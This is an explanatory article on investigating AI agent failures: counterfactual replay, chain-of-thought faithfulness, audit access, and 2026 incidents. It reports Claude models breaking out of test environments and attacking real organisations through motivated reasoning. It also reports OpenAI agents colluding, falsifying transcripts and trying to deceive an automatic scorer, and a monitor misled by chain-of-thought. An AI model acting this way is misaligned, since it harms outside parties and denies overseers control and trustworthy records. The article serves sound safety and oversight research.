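ρ̂(*t*, *a*′) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

Here *t* is the chosen step, *a*′ is the replacement action, *a*ₜ is the agent's original action, and *k* is the number of continuations (five). *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails. The researchers multiply the result by 100 and report it in points.

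The placebo is needed because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without the subtraction, a useless diagnosis would get credit for those successes. The program also removes or shortens any free text in the replacement action so that the diagnoser cannot use it to give the agent the answer.

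In one of the failed runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It took 44 steps, and the checking program found that the required email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen diagnosers proposed these corrections:

| Diagnosers | Step | Replacement action | Successes after replacement | Successes after original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 43 | Send a new version of the email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
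| Two | 43 | Send a new version of the email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Two | 34 | Look up one of the orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| One | 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| One | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Acting on the last diagnosis made things worse. The agent recovered in three of five attempts when step 42 was left unchanged, but never after the larger refund. Someone reading the log could easily have found that diagnosis plausible.

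The full test covered 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. Canale and Soulis kept only failures the agent tended to repeat, since a correction cannot prove much on a task the agent usually gets right. The best of the 13 diagnosers, xAI's Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 63, and the lowest scored +32.3.

These scores do not reliably rank the 13 models. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The models also did not all run at full effort. Claude Haiku 5.5, which came last, rose from +32.3 to +47.4 when the researchers let it reason for longer. Individual diagnoses were less stable than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74 percent of them.

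Five of the failures persisted in every continuation, regardless of the model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, so no single action could repair them.

Always choosing the last step works badly under this test. When the researchers required GPT-6.1 Sol to replace the final action in every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. They also calculated that GPT-6 Astra, which ranked eighth at repairing runs, would have ranked first if the score had rewarded choosing the same step as most other models.

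Knowing that a run failed can considerably help a reviewer diagnose it. Canale and Soulis had four of the models watch the same 62 failed runs as they unfolded, mixed with successful ones, and let them replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score was 14.5 points lower than when it diagnosed the runs afterward. The other three models showed no clear difference. A reviewer who blames a human supervisor for missing a mistake that is clear in the finished log therefore risks hindsight bias.

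Canale and Soulis warn that a repair can work without correcting the original cause. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. A diagnoser can repair the run by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by entering the right amount at step 40. Either repair gets full credit if the agent then succeeds. An operator can use either one to correct the payment, but to stop the error from recurring, it has to find out why the agent skipped the policy, which correcting the amount at step 40 would not show.

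The results come from one simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single small model. The method also needs an environment that the reviewer can restore exactly. A bank that had kept a copy of its database from the moment before a disputed payment could restore it. But if a customer had already received the agent's email and replied, the bank could not return the customer to their earlier state, so the reviewer would have to simulate the reply or end the replay there.

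## Can a language model's own account of its reasons be trusted?

Replay can show how to repair an agent's run without showing why the agent skipped the refund policy. The transcript often seems to contain the reason, because many language models write a chain of thought before they act. If the agent wrote "this customer has waited long enough, so I will skip the policy check", the reviewer has a plain explanation at the relevant step. If the agent gave no reason, the reviewer can cut the transcript at that step and ask the model for one. Both methods take little effort and don't require access to the model's weights, so reviewers tend to try them first.

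A model's account of its reasons can mislead, whether the model writes it while acting or in answer to a later question. Training teaches a model to write text that is plausible and leads to good results, but does not guarantee that the text includes everything that influenced an action. To answer a follow-up question, the model processes the transcript again along with the question and writes a likely reply, so its answer may be an inference from the same record the reviewer is reading. Researchers call an account "faithful" if it includes the factors that affected the output.

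### Tests with planted hints

To test whether a model's account is faithful, researchers need to know something that affected its answer, so they add a cue to the prompt themselves. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions with misleading cues. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was "(A)". In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

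In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, then counted how often the chain of thought mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. A reviewer who relied on Claude's chain of thought would therefore miss the hint's influence in three out of four cases.

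A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without mentioning it. An agent that works for hours usually has to write down its plans to follow them, so its chain of thought is a better guide to what it is trying to do. It may still be a poor guide to why the agent treated an action as acceptable, a question Anthropic had to investigate in 2026.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

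In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. In the runs at issue, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Staff started the review on 23 July, found all three the next day and published their report on 30 July.

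Anthropic missed some transcripts when it searched for cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search for them. Staff found the missing transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January, in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

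Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other evaluations and training records. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) for review. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the known incidents again is a weak test of the search. If the scans had an 80 percent chance of detecting each serious incident, they would still find all four known incidents 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). People could test the first scan by reading a random sample of the transcripts it discarded. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January.

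### The July explanation and its revision

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether the models behave as intended). On this account, the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. The evidence was the models' chain of thought, in which they regularly described the internet as a simulation.

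Anthropic revised this explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified its actions, and to recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The July report already contained evidence against its own explanation. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. A reviewer who records only that conclusion misses how weak the argument for it was.

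In July, Anthropic had also taken some comfort from the newest model in the incidents, an internal research model that stopped after recognising a real company. But when researchers restarted the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

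### Reading the reasoning

For the September review, Anthropic's researchers relied mainly on reading the models' actions and chains of thought, though they acknowledge that models do not always write out everything that affects them. To check Mythos 5's reasoning, they showed each tool result from the run separately to a fresh instance of the same model. These instances judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system.

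During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in only three cases, or about 1 percent. Its chain of thought treated 72 percent of the results as part of a simulation and ignored the question for the other 27 percent. (These percentages must cover only part of the run, since three of its 1,881 actions would be less than 0.2 percent.)

The model could therefore recognise evidence that it had dismissed during the run, but bias may not explain the whole gap. The fresh instances had not seen the prompt, which ruled out internet access. A careful person who had read the prompt would also have expected a simulation at first, then changed their mind as the evidence built up. If they began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result was three times as likely if the system was real, five independent results would bring the odds to 243 to 99 in favour of a real system,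 a probability of about 71 percent.

The researchers also asked the fresh instances directly whether each result was real, but nobody had asked Mythos 5 this during its run. The internal research model provides a fairer comparison because it spent part of its run discussing that question. In that part, it labelled 31 percent of the evidence as real, compared with 66 percent for a fresh instance, which is a smaller but still large gap.

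### Asking follow-up questions

The researchers also cut the transcripts at various points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it accepted in 88 percent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though signs that the internet was real had been accumulating. The share rose to about 40 percent after a compaction, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. The answers therefore seem to have depended heavily on the text around the question.

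Anthropic warns that Mythos 5's answers depended on how the researchers worded the question. A general question such as "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from a specific one such as "Are you connected to the real internet?" When the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, the model accepted the possibility of real harm 27 percent of the time, up from 13 percent.

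Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that had attacked a real company, said in 75 percent of samples that it had permission to access the system. The researchers then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system. In every answer to this follow-up, the model accepted that it had no permission. The answers alone don't show whether the follow-up prompted a better assessment or the model simply agreed with what the question implied. The internal research model likewise accepted in every answer that its reasoning had been at least partly biased, but only after the researchers had described the bias to it.

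### Editing the transcript and running it again

If a model acted for the reason it gave, undermining that reason should change what it does. Anthropic's researchers tested this by editing a transcript and restarting the model from it many times, a form of counterfactual replay called resampling. For longer continuations, a Claude model simulated the tools' replies.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened in the reruns |
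|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | The model wrote that it might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | The model never continued by its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative 22% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | The model acted on the target 67% of the time, compared with 69% without the edit |
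| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | This fell to 23%, almost all of it reading without changing anything |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | This fell to zero |

Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but part of the exercise. Its behaviour fits that account, because it changed its actions in response to evidence about permission but not to evidence that the company was real.

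The account in Mythos 5's chain of thought is less convincing. The added evidence made the model far more likely to write that the system might be real, but had no clear effect on its actions. A plain statement that the system was real did stop the original plan, so the question of simulation had some relevance. The results would fit a model that continues with its plan as long as the evidence leaves some room for doubt.

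Resampling also revealed an influence that is unlikely to appear in a chain of thought. When a reminder of which systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped 55 percent of the time, and with three turns, 40 percent. Anthropic suspects that this momentum from earlier turns contributed to the biased reasoning.

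The researchers note that neither their edits nor the made-up replies perfectly reproduce the original environment. The earlier part of the transcript also stays in place, so a model may continue harmful behaviour already in it. For these reasons, the 45 percent may not be the model's general rate of harmful behaviour. Comparing two edits at the same point is more reliable, because both reruns start from the same transcript.

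### Looking inside the model

The fourth method, interpretability, examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If these reflect something the written reasoning leaves out, the account may be incomplete.

Anthropic used two tools. A natural language autoencoder is trained to compress activations into a paragraph of ordinary text from which the original activations can be rebuilt. The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a particular word in a large collection of text. If a model writes that a website is simulated while its activations resemble those that usually precede "perhaps", it may be representing a doubt that it does not express.

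Using the template lens, the researchers found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control text. The autoencoder's description suggested a real environment in 44 (19 percent) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions and the template lens only scores single words. The autoencoder described some of the model's follow-up answers as building a justification for continuing. This may reveal a hidden motive, or it may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. The researchers found a stable signal of this kind in 103 of 2,430 answers, or 4 percent.

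### Why Anthropic still trusts the written accounts most

Despite these problems, Anthropic's researchers say they trust chains of thought and follow-up answers more than the other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Resampling and interpretability do not rely on a model's account of itself, but their results are sensitive to the experimental setup and leave more room for interpretation.

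Experience with a kind of evidence helps reviewers notice when an account is weak, though it does not make the evidence faithful. Much of the case against the July explanation came from the chain of thought. The model had written that publishing on the real internet would be wrong, and in five other places it wrote that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. The mistake in July was to treat the model's stated conclusion as proof of a belief. A reviewer can safely use the same text to reconstruct what the model planned and which arguments it produced, then use resampling to test whether those arguments made any difference.

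The other methods also depended on language models as judges. The researchers designed the automatic graders and read flagged outputs, but they could not check every classification. They are most confident in comparisons between conditions. If a grader wrongly adds five percentage points to both results, for example, the difference between them is still correct. Errors are less likely to cancel out in the comparison of 79 percent with 1 percent, because one figure comes from judgments about tool results and the other from a classification of the model's reasoning.

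Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can analyse it. It also signed an agreement with METR, which had already investigated the OpenAI incident, for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings on Anthropic's incidents by early December 2026, so the most detailed analysis of those incidents still comes from the company that built the models.

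### No definitive root cause

The open internet connection made the incidents possible, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's training to find out why the model reasoned as it did, but did not find a definitive cause.

A grader found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 percent late in training. If training had rewarded such reasoning, one would expect it to have become more common. The model sometimes justified reckless or dishonest actions by writing that a website was simulated, which was true in training. This kind of justification appeared in only about 0.025 percent of episodes. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulated settings may bias its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

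Anthropic also wrote 12 test scenarios to elicit biased reasoning, ran each five times per model, and had a grader score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged less than 2. Several older models scored worse than Mythos 5, averaging up to 5.9. Yet in a separate simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and no other model did so in more than 39 percent. A general tendency towards biased reasoning cannot by itself explain that difference.

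The researchers found that leaving out some training exercises likely contributed to the biased reasoning. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on exercises that taught it to respect boundaries. Some gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic instead released a version that employees found more usable, trained without these exercises. When researchers later gave more such exercises to a copy of the model from midway through training, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released version scored 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

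### A second investigation of the same model

In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real person's software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers were not yet sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

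The institute published its own investigation in October, on the same day as Anthropic's assessment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared the model's answers with its actions. They took the summary the model was working from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue from each edited summary in a simulated environment or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

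With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is roughly 3 to 31 percent.

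Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in three of the models. A reviewer who relied on Mythos 5's answers would have expected it to stop.

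Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 arguments they considered clearly invalid. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, which many human programmers also use. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they compared, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was a person, and a model arguing for that conclusion could have used sound evidence and would have needed bad arguments less.

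Simulations also make it hard to judge whether newer models are better. In another test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. But Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, and Anthropic's newer models wrote this much more often. The newer models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. The researchers left it out of the earlier comparison of answers and actions because it recognised simulations so often.

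### When the reasoning persuades the reviewer

A misleading chain of thought can also affect software that reviews transcripts. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor, a language model that checks transcripts afterwards for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because the chain of thought led it to classify the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

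The monitor detected the internal research model's incident largely because the model's chain of thought identified the harm. The harm was hard to see from the actions alone, so removing the reasoning would have made the incident harder to detect. A reviewer can guard against both errors by first judging the actions without the chain of thought, then reading the full transcript. The first step is similar to having a second decider judge a benefit claim without seeing the software's answer.

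This second reading may become less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the models AISI tests before release.

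## How much can reviewers without legal powers get to see?

Anthropic's study of Mythos 5 used full transcripts, a working copy of the model and records of its training. Few outsiders get all three. Someone whose claim was refused may have only the refusal letter, and a journalist may have a few hundred such letters from people who came forward. How much they can conclude depends on what the operator shows them and what evidence they can get without its consent.

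### Six kinds of access

| What the reviewer gets | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, such as refusal letters | Whether particular decisions were wrong, if the people affected can supply the facts | How often the system is wrong, unless the letters are a fair sample |
| Decision records | Error rates, differences between groups, and the inputs and version behind each decision | How the system would have treated a slightly different case |
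| The model to query | Whether changing one fact changes the decision | What inside the model causes the response, and whether this version made the past decisions |
| Weights and code | What each component did, and often an exact replay | Why training produced those weights |
| Training data | Which groups or cases were missing or mislabelled | How the finished model behaves |
| Staff | Who made the design choices, what they knew and what the records mean | Whether their account is accurate, if no records support it |

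A reviewer can work through the table in any order. For example, minutes or an interview would be enough to uncover HMRC's dropped payroll check.

Researchers usually classify access as black-, grey- or white-box, but they define these terms differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the weights and activations and retrain the model. Grey-box access includes some of the model's internal numbers, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), by contrast, grey-box access means logs, prompts and records of tool calls, without the model's internals. A reviewer who is offered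 "grey-box access" should therefore ask what it includes.

The forensic definition also applies to many operators. A bank that rents a language model can hand over all its logs but not the model's weights, because the supplier never shared them.

### How far queries can take a review

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot test the system's parts separately, so they cannot tell, for example, whether a chatbot's refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without correcting the underlying fault.

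With the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. The weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. Queries can only produce examples of the model adapting or not adapting. Finding that nothing in the model's activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence that it does not adapt to them.

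*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published nine months later, defends queries as the minimum access every auditor should get. It mainly argues that a query tests the finished system, whereas the same training data or design can produce many different models. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's ranking software gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. An auditor who had seen that formula could have asked the company to justify it, but could not have worked out exactly what users would see. Queries also expose fewer trade secrets, and an auditor can repeat the same test after the developer changes the model.

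The two papers disagree less than this suggests. The paper defending queries accepts that they are often insufficient, partly because they reveal nothing about a developer's intentions, which American law often considers when assigning blame. It recommends that auditors first state the hypothesis they want to test, then work out what further evidence they need to test it. Casper and colleagues would start with deeper access wherever the stakes are high.

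When a reviewer queries a system about past decisions, the operator may have already replaced the model that made them. Neither argument directly addresses this further weakness of queries. Decision records are often more useful, and a reviewer who has both the records and query access can try to replay the decisions.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs don't need to estimate them from repeated samples. If a model answers a claim with one word and no reasoning, a single run could show a 52 percent chance of "refuse". Without the probabilities, a reviewer might need 1,000 runs to get a good estimate. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders studying the most advanced models can often only query them, and only with the developer's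 permission.

### Why complex models are harder to test from outside

An operator that knows it is being tested could answer the auditor's queries correctly and treat everyone else differently. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, 2024) studies how well an audit can withstand this. The auditor wants an estimate that stays accurate even if the operator later changes the model, as long as the new model would still give the same answers to the auditor's queries.

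Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants with different incomes, and the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above some fixed income. The auditor asks about the applicant with the middle income, then about the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. After at most 14 queries, the auditor knows all 10,000 decisions and can calculate the exact approval rates for men and women. The lender cannot change any of those decisions without contradicting its answers or abandoning the rule.

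Suppose the lender uses a model flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions. From 14 answers, the auditor learns only those 14 decisions and can't infer any of the other 9,986. Godinot proved that, for such a model, no way of choosing queries beats picking applicants at random to compare the approval rates of two groups. Experiments on popular types of model confirmed that the more flexible ones were harder to audit robustly. Random sampling takes about 400 queries per group to estimate each approval rate to within five percentage points, and the lender can still treat the unsampled applicants differently.

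A retrospective review can avoid part of this problem by sampling from decisions the operator has already made, because the operator did not know at the time which cases a reviewer would pick. The reviewer still needs a complete list of decisions and some assurance that nobody has altered it.

### Getting evidence without the operator's consent

Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* describes several ways to study an algorithm from outside. Auditors can examine published code, collect results from volunteers, copy public results automatically, or create fake users and vary one characteristic at a time. Tests with fake users mainly show what a system does now, but volunteers may have records of past decisions. In the United States, an anti-hacking law, copyright and websites' terms of service can expose auditors to lawsuits, and many cannot afford to defend themselves.

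Reviewers without legal powers can sometimes rely on the rights of the people affected. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. One Uber driver's records show what that driver earned, but not whether the company's software treated other drivers differently. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and Datta (2025) worked with drivers and trade union organisers to analyse the combined records of 258 British drivers, covering 1.5 million trips.

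Binns and colleagues compared trips before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which varies fares and pay from trip to trip. Afterwards, drivers' pay fell and Uber's cut rose. Drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs, their pay and work became less predictable, and the differences between drivers grew. The researchers could establish all this without seeing Uber's formula. But drivers who join a study with union organisers may not be typical, and a comparison over time can't by itself separate the effect of the software from other changes, such as a rise in the number of drivers.

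A lawsuit can require an operator to disclose records, but the other side may be unable to tell whether the disclosure is complete. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash, and Tesla said it could not find them. A forensic expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's own computer, which showed that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers soon afterwards. As with Humboldt County's paper ballots, a second copy outside the operator's control revealed a gap in the official record. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the crash record. In August 2025 a jury found the company 33 percent responsible for the crash.

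People in the European Union can also demand an explanation of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The EU's Court of Justice held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets that standard. It may be enough to tell her how different data about her would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

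The credit agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. According to the court, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's in each case. National law cannot impose a blanket exclusion on information that might reveal a trade secret. The customer therefore has someone who can check the claim of secrecy, though she may never see the material herself. The company still writes the explanation, so she has nothing to compare it with, which is the problem Bordt and colleagues identified.

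### An invited investigation at OpenAI

None of these routes would have given outsiders the transcripts of the OpenAI agents that, in July 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could examine the attack from its own side, and it counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But investigators needed OpenAI's records to learn why the agents had acted.

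OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They describe their work in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, by their own estimate.

The original plan allowed two days on site. The investigators' first report raised questions about how OpenAI had chosen the data, and the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped prepare the attack but did not take part in it. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, selected by searching for any agent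 that had used the agents' main message board.

The investigators eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, many of them fragments of larger files. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board during the main week. The agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts.

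OpenAI's agents were taking a test in which each had to exploit a given software flaw, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

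The investigators could not query the internal model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, so they could not use replay to test their explanation on it, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too. The investigators did speak to nine OpenAI researchers and could request further data.

They also had far too much material to read themselves. A transcript of two million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take 65 people a full working year. The investigators instead gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for the other 5 percent or so of the agents in the incident.

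The investigators checked samples by hand and found errors they had missed for some time. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made that agent's conduct look better than it was. The investigators did not catch the model lying about the incident but could not rule out that it had. Having an unrelated model analyze some of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

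### The dispute over independence

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they were given, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the incident. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

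The company could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where noted, but readers cannot check this themselves.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI objected that everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", as Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports. They want a federal body modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel evidence. US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter of 9 September whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood.

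An invitation can influence investigators even if no one tells them what to write, because they may want to be invited again. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from admitting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that such considerations affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

In the report's favour, it corrected OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive, and it explains how the investigators obtained each dataset and what was missing. The return visits also changed the investigators' understanding. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. Outsiders would have had less reason to believe any of this if OpenAI had written the whole account itself.

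The excluded questions also mattered, and the public had to rely on OpenAI for answers to some of them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's own technical report, published the same day, disclosed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The invited investigators had not examined this and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but weak evidence of how well the company had supervised them.

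### What a fuller investigation would need

METR had published proposals for such investigations on 28 July, the day before its staff arrived at OpenAI. It wants companies to track incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to let independent researchers lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder describes the access this would require, most of which OpenAI did not provide in August.

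| METR's proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
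| For the most thorough investigations, retraining without parts of the data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site |

Reviewers have since gained wider access in some cases. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents, so METR's investigators can look for a wider pattern. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found new weaknesses. Both arrangements still depend on the companies' consent.

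Developers worry that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, as METR's staff did, or run their tests through an interface that never releases the model's weights. Contracts could require auditors to keep what they see confidential, as they do for financial auditors. On-site work has precedents in other sensitive industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

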